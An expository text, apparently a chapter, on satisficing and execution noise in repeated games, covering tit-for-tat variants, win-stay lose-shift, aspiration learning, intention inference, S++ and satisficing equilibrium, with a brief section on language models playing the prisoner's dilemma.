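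According to *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025), an agent that is unsure where to set α should usually err on the low side, because aiming too high does more harm than aiming too low by the same amount. In the earlier search problem, where the best aspiration level was 0.8, setting it 0.15 too high reduces the net gain by 0.225, while setting it 0.15 too low reduces it by only 0.032. The advice can reverse when searching also teaches the agent what payoffs are available, because this makes each extra look more valuable.

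## Can cooperation survive when players act by mistake?

In a repeated game, an agent's mistake may change its later payoffs, because its partner can respond as if the mistake were deliberate. A slot machine's average payout, by contrast, doesn't depend on the agent's past actions.

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for many rounds without knowing which will be the last. Each action flips with probability ε. After each round, both players see what each of them did, but not what the other intended. Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate that they lacked in a single round, because a partner can reward cooperation later. A mistake can also do more damage than in a single round, because it can affect how both players act in later rounds.

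### What slips do to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that Anatol Rapoport suggested the strategy and that it became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes cooperate forever and each get 3 per round.

Suppose that one of them defects by accident. Its partner retaliates in the next round, while the player who slipped copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, so each alternates between getting 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5, until another slip either restores cooperation or makes both defect. If both defect, each gets 1 per round until someone slips again.

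The long-run average follows from counting slips. A player's action in round t copies its partner's action in round t − 1, which copied the player's own action in round t − 2, and so on back to the start. Each copy adds another chance of a flip, so the probability that a player actually cooperates in round t is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t.

Each player's probability of cooperating approaches one half for any error rate ε between 0 and ½. The two players' actions in a given round depend on separate sets of slips, so they are independent, and all four outcomes become equally likely. The average payoff therefore approaches (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

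A lower error rate only delays the decline. With ε = 0.01, the expected payoff is 2.99 in the first round, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.27 in round 200. Tit-for-tat can therefore do well in a short game with rare slips, but not in a long one. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. He proposed adding some unconditional generosity to remedy this.

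### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. A higher q ends cycles of retaliation sooner but makes defection more tempting. The best q is the highest value at which the other player still gains nothing by defecting.

Generous tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's last action, so that player has just three plans to compare. Ignoring slips, they pay:

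| Plan against generous tit-for-tat | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 |
| Always defect | 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q |
| Alternate between defecting and cooperating | (5 + 3q)/2 |

Constant defection beats cooperation if q is above 1/2. Alternation beats it if q is above 1/3, so 1/3 is the limit. In terms of the payoffs T, R, P and S, the limit is

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

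With q = 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before someone forgives. Molander's generosity avoids the risk of exploitation in the sense that a constant defector gets 2.33 per round, which is more than the 1 it gets from tit-for-tat but less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

The limit of 1/3 applies when slips are rare. Noise makes rewards and punishments less reliable, so the player has to make the difference between them larger. With slips at ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.23, so the player has less room to forgive even though there are more accidents.

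Generous strategies can also win when strategies compete. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes a 1992 simulation with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one that was almost tit-for-tat. Like generous tit-for-tat, they all responded only to the other player's last action. The strategy close to tit-for-tat eventually declined, and generous tit-for-tat drove all the others to extinction. The 2015 paper proves a similar result for three competing strategies, but only for some starting mixtures.

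### Win-stay, lose-shift as satisficing

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration level α, and otherwise switches. Suppose that α is above 1 and no higher than 3, so that payoffs of 3 and 5 are good enough while 0 and 1 are not. If the agent slips while playing a partner with the same rule, they recover in two rounds:

| Round | Agent | Partner | Payoffs | What each does next |
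|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 | Agent stays, partner switches |
| Next | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 | Both switch |
| After that | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 | Both stay |

The slip costs the agent nothing, since 5 + 1 equals the 3 + 3 it would have had. It costs the partner 5.

The aspiration level has to be in the right range. Each range of α produces a different strategy, and *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists how often two players with the same strategy cooperate when errors are very rare:

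| Aspiration level | When the player switches | Share of cooperative actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or lower | Never | 1/2 |
| Above 0 and up to 1 | After 0 | 0 |
| Above 1 and up to 3 | After 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Above 3 and up to 5 | After 0, 1 or 3 | 1/2 |
| Above 5 | Always | 1/2 |

In a single round, no aspiration level made cooperation the better choice. In repeated play, a satisficer with an aspiration level α above 1 and up to 3 sustains cooperation without knowing anything about its partner's strategy. A satisficer that accepts a payoff of 1 never leaves mutual defection on purpose, and one that requires 5 abandons mutual cooperation as soon as the players reach it.

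*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports that win-stay, lose-shift had unexpected success in simulations where strategies mutated and competed. But the same feature that helps it recover is also a weakness. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that, after suffering a defection, win-stay, lose-shift waits for the other player to defect before it cooperates again, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the other player to cooperate.

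Against a player who always defects, win-stay, lose-shift gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. Both payoffs fall below its aspiration level, so it switches after every round, and if that level is fixed, it never stops switching. It averages 0.5, while the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

The defector's payoff of 3 equals what it would get from mutual cooperation. If cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b, win-stay, lose-shift is a Nash equilibrium when errors are rare and b is at least 2c. For the payoffs here, the equivalent condition is 2R ≥ T + P, which holds only with equality because both sides are 6, so even a little noise favours the defector. At ε = 0.1, a constant defector earns 2.85 against win-stay, lose-shift, while a second win-stay, lose-shift player earns 2.60.

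The timing of moves also matters. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that when players take turns and sometimes err, a stable cooperative strategy has to randomise after mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't randomise. It cooperates if its own last action matched the other player's and defects if the two differed, so when players take turns, a single mistake starts an endless cycle of two defections followed by one cooperation.

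### Contrition and tournaments with noise

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both players then go back to cooperating. Each gets 5 over the two rounds of mistake and retaliation, instead of 6. The rule depends on the players agreeing about who defected first, so observation noise can make it fail.

The averages below come from counting how often each pair is in each situation. The last two columns ignore slips and the opening round.

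| Strategy | Against itself, ε = 0.01 | Against itself, ε = 0.1 | Against a constant defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.89 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.5 | 3 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best here, but a strategy also has to cope with partners that play differently. *When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) looked for alternatives to tit-for-tat in noisy games. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) then compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift in a noisy tournament. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had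 adapted, and win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

### Working out what the other player meant

Each of these strategies responds to accidental and deliberate defections in the same way. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes, however, that a defection that looks like an error may be a ploy. A maximiser would estimate how likely each explanation is and choose its reply accordingly.

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that does this. Its model of the game treats both players' intentions as hidden and their executed actions as noisy evidence about them. Suppose that the agent knows ε and thinks, before the round, that its partner will intend to cooperate with probability p. If the partner then defects, Bayes' rule gives

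P(partner meant to cooperate) = εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

Suppose a partner intends to cooperate with probability p, but does the opposite of what it intends with probability ε. If ε = 0.1, the probability that an observed defection was a mistake is 0.68 when p = 0.95, but only 0.31 when p = 0.8. A mistake is the more likely explanation exactly when p > 1 − ε, so the agent needs more trust in its partner to excuse a defection when mistakes are rare.

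An agent that considers h rounds together can forgive more than one defection. Mahadew and Shock compare two possibilities: the partner meant to cooperate in every round, which has a prior probability of p^h, or it meant to defect in every round. The largest number of defections that the agent puts down to noise is

k* = ⌊½(h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε))⌋,

where the outer brackets mean rounding down. For h = 5, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.907, k* is 2. The formula leaves out partners with mixed intentions. Mahadew and Shock checked the effect of including them and found that it lowered the limit by at most one defection in the cases they examined.

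The agent doesn't know p in advance. It learns how its partner behaves by counting the partner's responses to each situation, starting with equal counts for every possibility. It chooses actions by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience that gives weight to both preferred outcomes and gaining information. It is therefore not strictly an expected-utility maximiser, although a maximiser planning for a long game would also value information that improves its later choices.

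### How well does intention inference work?

Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with a similar one that considers only executed actions. They tested six noise levels from 0 to 0.25 and ran each pairing 30 times, with a different random seed and 5,000 rounds per run.

Against tit-for-tat, the inferring agent had a steady advantage that disappeared only at ε = 0.25. It usually settled on cooperation after an early learning period. At ε = 0.1, 70% of rounds ended in mutual cooperation.

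The payoff advantage seems small. In the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose settings, the selected versions of the two agents scored within 0.04 points per round of each other at every noise level up to 0.25. At ε = 0.1, both averaged 2.57.

A player who always intends to cooperate would average 2.64 against tit-for-tat at this noise level, and no strategy does better in a long game. Tit-for-tat responds to what the other player did, so retaliating against it only provokes another defection, even if the first one was a mistake. Inference helps an agent discover that it should keep cooperating, but an agent that already knows its partner plays tit-for-tat doesn't need to interpret each defection.

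Looking ahead matters more. In the shorter runs, agents that planned only one round ahead almost never achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, because defection always has the higher payoff in a single round. Curiosity was also essential. When Mahadew and Shock removed the value of information in runs with noise, neither agent reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds.

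Against win-stay, lose-shift, both agents stopped cooperating at every noise level above 0 but still scored well, because they learned to defect constantly and earned alternating payoffs of 5 and 1. This fits the payoffs worked out above, where constant defection scores the same as cooperation without noise and more with it. The inferring agent scored slightly less than the other agent because it readily excused defections, which delayed its switch to constant defection.

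The inferring agent also had an advantage in the comparison because it knew the true ε and its rival didn't. Mahadew and Shock argue that the rival could not have used this information without a model of intentions. They also report that giving the rival initial beliefs that reflect the noise closes much of the gap, though it distorts what the rival learns. Part of the inferring agent's advantage therefore comes from knowing that slips happen, rather than from interpreting each one.

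The benefit also depends on the game. The two agents performed about equally well in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation yields 4 and defecting against a cooperator yields only 3, so neither player is tempted to exploit the other.

### Why two good inferrers can fail together

When the inferring agent played a copy of itself, cooperation collapsed between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15. The table shows what the agents had learned by round 500, where p is the chance that a partner will intend to cooperate after both have done so. The last column is (1 − ε)², the rate of mutual cooperation if both players always intended to cooperate.

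| ε | Learned p | p^5 | Defections forgiven in five rounds | Actual mutual cooperation | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.790 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.614 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.255 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Partners became hostile more often, but the agents could still reliably tell hostility from accidents. At ε = 0.15, a partner who meant to cooperate in all five rounds would stay within the limit of two defections 97.3% of the time, while one who meant to defect in all five would stay within it only 2.7% of the time.

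The hostility begins when one agent defects by mistake and the other has just enough doubt to conclude that the defection was deliberate. The second agent decides to retaliate. The first correctly infers that its partner now means to defect, so it retaliates too. Both agents add these defections to their counts, which lowers p and makes the next accident harder to excuse, even if each has judged the other correctly since the initial mistake.

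Tit-for-tat prevents this spiral because it has no beliefs that a mistake could distort. It retaliates against a defection but cooperates again once its partner does. An agent that learns its partner's habits by counting assumes that those habits are fixed, which is true of tit-for-tat but not of another learner.

Planning further ahead can make things worse. More rounds give better evidence about intentions, but also make it less likely that a partner will mean to cooperate in all of them. With p = 0.907, that probability falls from 0.61 over five rounds to 0.46 over eight. In the table, p^5 closely matches the actual cooperation rate, though Mahadew and Shock point out that three noise levels can't establish a general relationship.

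Agents cooperated more when they updated their model of the partner less often. In the shorter runs with ε = 0.05 and five-round planning, they cooperated with each other in 16% of rounds when they updated every 5 rounds, and in 82% when they updated every 50. Frequent updates made their trust more sensitive to runs of bad luck.

Starting beliefs mattered even more at high noise. When both agents began by expecting a partner to reciprocate, mutual cooperation at ε = 0.15 was 71%, almost the highest possible rate. It was 26% with equal starting counts and 14% when they began by expecting defection. Mahadew and Shock describe the collapse as a property of mutual inference, but two inferrers can avoid it at the same noise level if they start with enough trust. An agent that doesn't know its partner may have no grounds for that trust.

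A more sophisticated maximiser could anticipate the spiral by modelling what its partner believes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) provides a general way to do this. Its agent has beliefs about its surroundings and about the other agent's preferences, abilities and beliefs, and updates them all by Bayes' rule. Such an agent could predict that its partner will interpret retaliation as hostility.

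An agent modelling its partner may find that the partner is also modelling it, including its beliefs about the partner, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that an agent can approximate a solution by stopping after a fixed number of levels of modelling, but it can only approach the exact solution. A maximiser then has to decide how many levels are worth the effort, which is the problem of limited calculation that led Simon to satisficing.

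### Do language models make slips?

Researchers can add execution noise to a language model's play by having it write a strategy and then flipping some of the actions the strategy chooses. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did this with four models, which wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Simulated populations of 12 agents used these strategies, and more successful types replaced less successful ones until one type remained.

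When simulations started with equal numbers of each type of agent, flipping 10% of actions made aggressive agents more likely to take over for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. It made cooperative agents less likely to take over for eleven of the twelve. For one set of strategies by GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of simulations that ended with only cooperative agents fell from 70% to 42%.

A model's error rate is harder to establish when the model chooses each action itself. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had six commercial models play ten-round games against copies of themselves. They compared each player's actions with four simple strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. On average, the models departed from the nearest strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds, with Grok 4.20 and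 Qwen3 at the low end and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano at the high end.

These figures may not be reliable values of ε, and Han and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. A model may be perfectly following a fifth strategy, such as generous tit-for-tat, which would seem to make errors whenever its forgiveness didn't fit any of the four. The models' choices also depended more on their own previous action than on their partner's, which isn't true of any of the four strategies. And because the models were told that the game would last ten rounds, some late defections may have been deliberate.

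The departures also changed with the scale of the payoffs. When Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by 100,000, Qwen3's average rose from 0.27 rounds per game to 1.14, while Grok's fell from 0.92 to 0.37. The multiplication did not change the incentives, and there is no obvious reason why an error that occurs after a model has chosen would depend on scale.

The clearest evidence comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which departed from the nearest strategy in 11% of rounds. Han and colleagues logged how their program parsed each of the model's 40,000 decisions, and no parsing failure ever led to a second request or a default action. Most of the departures were therefore probably the model's choices, not execution errors. A partner that treated them all as execution errors would excuse defections the model had chosen.

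## Where do players end up when each one satisfices?

Win-stay, lose-shift keeps two players cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma only if the aspiration level α is above 1 and no higher than 3. A player who doesn't know the payoffs can't pick such a level in advance, but it can start with any level and adjust that level towards the payoffs it gets.

### Learning what to expect

In the standard model of aspiration learning, a player applies three rules after each round:

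1. If the payoff was at least α, repeat the action.
2. If the payoff was lower, switch with a probability that grows with the shortfall but never reaches 1.
3. Replace α with λα + (1 − λ) × payoff, where λ is between 0 and 1.

A higher λ makes α move more slowly. The player needs to remember only its last action, its last payoff and α, and it doesn't need to know that other players exist.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the chance of switching is one tenth of the shortfall. Two players have been cooperating for a long time, so each expects 3. Then something unrelated to the game raises the agent's α to 3.5. The table shows one way play could continue, using the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent's entry comes first in each pair.

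| Round | Actions | Payoffs | α during the round | Chance of switching afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.50, 3.00 | 5%, 0% |
| 2 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 3.45, 3.00 | 0%, 30% |
| 3 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 3.61, 2.70 | 26%, 17% |
| 4 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.34, 2.53 | 3%, 0% |

The agent happens to switch to defection after round 1 and gets 5. Its partner gets 0 and then defects too, leaving both dissatisfied. In the table, both then switch back to cooperation at once, which has only about a 4% chance. If just one had switched, it would have got 0 and stayed dissatisfied, and the search would have continued. From round 4 on, the partner is satisfied and the agent's shortfall shrinks by a tenth each round. The chance that the agent never switches again is about 71%.

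### Why two satisficers cooperate

Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues (1996) proved in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation* that this kind of learning leads to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each player's α occasionally "trembles", or jumps to a random value around its current one. If α moves slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. The published version by Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) also covers games of coordination and common interest.

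*Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) explains the reasoning for a related bargaining game, and a similar argument works here. Without trembles, the players eventually repeat one pair of actions forever, and each player's α approaches the payoff it keeps getting. Any pair of actions can last. A player can even keep cooperating with a constant defector because it has come to expect a payoff of 0.

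Trembles make some of these pairs less durable than others. In mutual defection, both players expect a payoff of 1. If one player's α jumps to 2, it is no longer content and may try cooperating. It then gets 0, but its partner gets 5 and starts to expect more than 1. Now neither is content with mutual defection, and they keep changing their actions until they find mutual cooperation, which satisfies both.

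Mutual cooperation is harder to upset. A tremble can set off a defection, as in the table, but both players still expect about 3. They would become content with mutual defection only if they kept defecting until both aspiration levels had fallen to about 1, which is unlikely when α moves slowly. If both players defect while expecting 3, and switch as in the table, the chance that neither ever switches again is 42% when λ is 0.5, 1.5% when λ is 0.9, and practically zero when λ is 0.99.

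Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, point out that a defector's gain doesn't last, because its partner soon becomes dissatisfied and defects too. The players therefore don't learn that defection gives a higher payoff. The partner's response looks like deliberate punishment, although neither player is trying to influence the other. This outcome depends on the same two players meeting repeatedly. If each round brought a new partner from a large population, a defector's past victims would have no chance to respond, and defection would keep giving a higher payoff.

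Satisficing also works in games of mutual interest, where one outcome is best for everyone. Amit Pazgal studied such games in 1997, and Napel describes the findings as similar to those of Ray and colleagues.

The theorem describes long-run play, which may take a very long time to emerge. If trembles occur about once in a million rounds, two players who begin with mutual defection and expect nothing better can keep defecting for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

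### What mistaken actions do

The trembles in the theorem change a player's aspiration level α, but the player still takes the action it chose. The theorem therefore doesn't cover execution errors.

Napel remarks that in his bargaining game, little would change if the players also trembled when carrying out their actions. The same seems plausible in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a defector who expects 1 cooperates by mistake and gets 0. Under the switching rule in the example, it has at most a 10% chance of switching back after each round. Its partner may therefore get 5 several times in a row and come to expect more than mutual defection yields, so a mistake can disrupt mutual defection much as a tremble does. This assumes that a player repeats the action it executed rather than the one it intended.

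Mistakes do more damage in a model that Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) analyse in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*. Each player has a fixed α and a probability of cooperating. A player becomes more likely to repeat an action after a payoff above α and less likely after a payoff below it. How much the probability changes depends on how far the payoff is from α and on a learning rate between 0 and 1.

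In their main example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and α is 2. If the players make no mistakes, they are certain to end up cooperating, but it may take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.5, both were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds, but with a rate of 1/16, each player's probability of cooperating was still close to 0.37 after more than two million rounds.

Mistakes prevent the players from settling into stable behaviour. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.5 and each player cooperates with probability 0.99. Another round of mutual cooperation raises this to 0.9925, but if one player defects, the probability falls to 0.495 for both, because defecting gave one player a good result and cooperating gave the other a bad one. In simulations where one action in a thousand went wrong, these mistakes repeatedly disrupted cooperation. The players soon recovered with a learning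 rate of 0.5, but usually took much longer with a rate of 0.25.

A low aspiration level makes the problem worse. If α is 0.5, the players are content with mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. When both began with a 0.9 probability of cooperating and made no mistakes, about 70% of the simulations ended in cooperation and 30% in defection. When the players made occasional mistakes, the simulations suggested that only mutual defection lasts. Cooperation can end after a single mistaken defection. If a player cooperates by mistake during mutual defection, that player earns 0 and the other earns 4, which reinforces defection.

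The two models differ in more than the kind of noise. In the 2008 analysis, α is fixed and the players have no built-in tendency to repeat their last action. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that slips are worse than trembles, but it shows that the 1998 theorem can't be taken as a guarantee for satisficers who make execution errors.

### Tests against other learning algorithms

Programmers can use aspiration learning in games with many players and actions. Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (2003), tested it in an extended prisoner's dilemma. Each of N players has M units of a resource and decides how many to give to a common project. A player who gives u units while the others give U in total gets

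[(1 − bN)u + U] / [NM(1 − b)],

where b is between 1/N and 1. Since 1 − bN is negative, every unit that a player gives reduces its own payoff. Yet all the players get 1 if they give everything, and 0 if they give nothing. With two players, one unit each and b = 0.6, the payoffs are 1.25 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.25 for a lone cooperator.

Their satisficer repeats its action if the payoff was at least α, and otherwise picks an action at random. It doesn't know the payoffs or see what the others do. In the main tests, α started above 1 and fell slowly, so the first outcome that satisfied everyone was usually the one in which they all gave everything.

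Stimpson and Goodrich ran 500 games for each setting. Two satisficers earned high average payoffs, which declined gradually as the number of possible actions grew. Larger groups found cooperation harder. With ten players and a moderate number of units, the average payoff approached 0.5.

Two other kinds of learner did worse. Belief-based learners estimate how often the others choose each action, then favour the replies with the highest expected payoffs. In this game, giving a unit lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, so the estimates don't affect the choice. With five players and three units each, belief-based learners averaged 0.5 when they chose at random, but only 0.012 when they almost always chose the reply with the highest expected payoff.

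Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the payoffs it has produced, also tended towards defection. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008), Q-learners cooperated 40% of the time in pairs, 35% in groups of three and 20% in groups of ten.

These comparisons favour satisficing over short-sighted maximising. The belief-based learners chose the best reply to the others' present behaviour and ignored how their own choices would change it. A maximiser that knew its partners were satisficers could plan for their reactions, and might then cooperate with them or try to exploit them.

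A satisficer can protect itself against players who never cooperate. When it faces a constant defector in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it can stop switching, unlike win-stay, lose-shift with a fixed α. Once α has fallen below 1, the satisficer keeps defecting and gets 1 per round.

With more than two actions, a satisficer can miss the best reply. As α falls, giving nothing is for a time the only acceptable action. If the player doesn't happen to try it then, α may fall so low that the player settles for giving one unit. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that slow enough updating makes this as unlikely as one wants. Their formula guarantees that a player with three units and λ = 0.99 learns to give nothing with a probability of more than 99.99%. The guaranteed probability is only about 56% if λ is 0.9, or about 60% if λ is 0.99 but the player has ten units. Slower updating also makes learning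 take longer, with the time roughly proportional to 1/(1 − λ).

### Being exploited and settling for too little

An opponent who adapts is more dangerous than one who always defects. Crandall and Goodrich describe a method called pumping, which works by raising the satisficer's expectations. In their example, the satisficer gets these payoffs and the opponent loses the same amounts:

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
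|---|---|---|
| Satisficer plays A | 4 | −9 |
| Satisficer plays B | 3 | 2 |

Playing B guarantees at least 2. The opponent first keeps the satisficer's payoffs low, until α is below 2 and the satisficer settles on B. The opponent then plays action a for a while, so the satisficer gets 3 and α rises above 2. When the opponent goes back to b, 2 is no longer good enough, so the satisficer tries A and loses 9, and the opponent can start again.

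The opponent in this example knew α and the satisficer's next action. Slower updating reduced the damage, and the satisficer's average payoff approached 2 as λ approached 1. But if the game also has an action that never pays more than 1.8, repeated pumping can eventually lead the satisficer to settle on that action permanently. Even without knowing α or the satisficer's next action, a standard learning algorithm learned to hold the satisficer below 2 in a game of this kind when λ was 0.99, though not when λ was 0.999.

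Satisficers can also settle for too little when nobody is trying to exploit them. In another of Crandall and Goodrich's games, the first player has a safe action that always pays 88. The best joint outcome pays the first player 100 and its partner 75, but the first player has to take a risk to reach it. If both start with an α of 100, the first player's α falls to 88 before its partner's falls to 75. The first player then settles on the safe action, and its partner never gets more than 50.

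Players who follow the basic rule can't learn to take turns, because they look for a single action to repeat. In a game where two players could average 50 each by alternating between payoffs of 100 and 0, the satisficers averaged about 33. They did better in a version of the stag hunt where cooperation was best for both but risky. Each satisficer got 100, while three other kinds of learner played safe and got 50.

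Crandall and Goodrich's remedy, the algorithm SALT, occasionally resets α and learns which values of α lead to high payoffs. If high aspirations keep leading to losses, it learns to use the action with the best guaranteed payoff. They proved that, under some conditions on its settings, its long-run average payoff is at least about as high as this guarantee, whatever the other players do. They call SALT a "trembling-hand" algorithm, but as in the 1998 theorem, the trembles affect α, not the action.

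### Does stubbornness pay?

When two outcomes are both efficient but favour different players, the players' temperaments can determine which one they reach. Napel studied this with a small version of the ultimatum game. The proposer can offer an equal split, which gives each player 2, or an unequal one, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. The responder can reject the unequal offer, in which case both get 0.

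Standard game theory predicts the unequal split, because a responder who cares only about its own payoff prefers 1 to 0. Satisficers may settle on either split. Napel proved that with slow updating and rare trembles, they almost always avoid rejection. In the main simulation, α trembled about once in 20 rounds and λ was 0.8. The players divided the money equally in about 62% of rounds and unequally in 37%, and the responder rejected an offer in 1.5%.

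Napel then varied one player's characteristics at a time. A player earned more if it was slower to change its action after a big disappointment, or slower to lower its α. When the proposer expects more than 2 and the responder expects more than 1, no outcome satisfies both. The player who gives in first usually gets the split it likes less. However, if both players were slow to change their actions, the responder rejected more offers and the players earned less in total.

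Players also did better if they reacted strongly to small disappointments or had large and frequent trembles. An upward jump in α makes a player challenge an arrangement that favours the other, while a downward jump usually changes nothing because the player is content with what it already gets. These findings concern bargaining between two satisficers, so they don't show that stubbornness works against an opponent who can recognise it and plan around it.

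### Satisficing over whole strategies

S++ applies its aspiration level, α, to strategies instead of single actions. It derives a set of strategies from a description of the game. Some try to bully the other player, some propose a fair arrangement, and some learn the best reply. S++ calculates the highest payoff each strategy could achieve and considers only strategies that could meet α. It follows one of these for several rounds, then adjusts α towards the average payoff it received.

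*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared S++ with 24 other algorithms in a wide range of two-player games in which each player has two actions. It ranked the algorithms on six measures of success, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in a changing population. Each measure was applied to games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, which gave 18 rankings. The table shows some of the results, with 1 as the top rank. S is a simpler version of S++ that doesn't first rule out strategies that can't meet α.

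| Algorithm | Best rank | Average rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| S | 3 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Fictitious play (best reply to past behaviour) | 1 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Q-learning | 4 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 8 | 15.3 | 23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 17.6 | 25 |
| Random choice | 23 | 24.4 | 25 |

Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do well in the prisoner's dilemma, but they were less reliable in other games, especially long ones, because they don't adapt to their partners. S++ was the only machine-learning algorithm in the comparison that quickly learned to cooperate with a copy of itself across the whole set of games.

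S++ combines satisficing with maximising, so its success doesn't clearly show that satisficing is better. It satisfices when it chooses a strategy, but several of the strategies available to it calculate best replies. It also needs to know the game's payoffs, unlike the simpler satisficers.

S++ had more trouble cooperating with people. In four repeated games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and a human partner reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then created S#, a version of S++ that can send messages about its plans and consider its partner's messages when it chooses a strategy. Sending a message doesn't reduce a player's payoff or commit either player to an action.

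In the last of three studies with S#, 66 volunteers played three games against each other and against S# without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them, though it does much better with copies of itself. People and S# may therefore need a way to explain their intentions as well as a good rule for choosing actions.

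### When is everyone's choice good enough?

Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, relax the Nash condition that everyone must give a best reply to what the others do. Each player i has a number k_i, and its action is good enough if it is among the player's k_i best replies. More exactly, the action's rank is

1 + the number of the player's other actions that it would strictly prefer, given what the others do,

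and the rank must be no higher than k_i. A satisficing equilibrium is a set of actions that meets this condition for every player. If every k_i is 1, it is a Nash equilibrium without randomisation.

This standard uses only the order of a player's preferences, unlike an aspiration level, which is a payoff. Crandall and Goodrich use the same name, taken from Wynn Stirling, for an outcome that meets every player's α. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only such outcome if α is above 1 and no higher than 3. Under Pradelski and Tarbush's definition, all four outcomes qualify if each player accepts either of its two best replies, because each player has only two actions. Their equilibrium therefore allows mutual cooperation but does not predict it.

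It is more informative in games with more actions. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation.

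If second-best replies are also good enough, there are three equilibria. Both players ask for 20, or either player asks for 20 while the other asks for 19. In an experiment by Arad and Rubinstein, people tended to make high requests, which is consistent with values of k up to 4. But Nash equilibrium with randomisation also fits the data, so the experiment doesn't show that people satisfice.

A satisficing equilibrium doesn't always exist. In two-player games with ten actions per player, one is guaranteed if each player accepts any of its six best replies, but not if each accepts only its five best.

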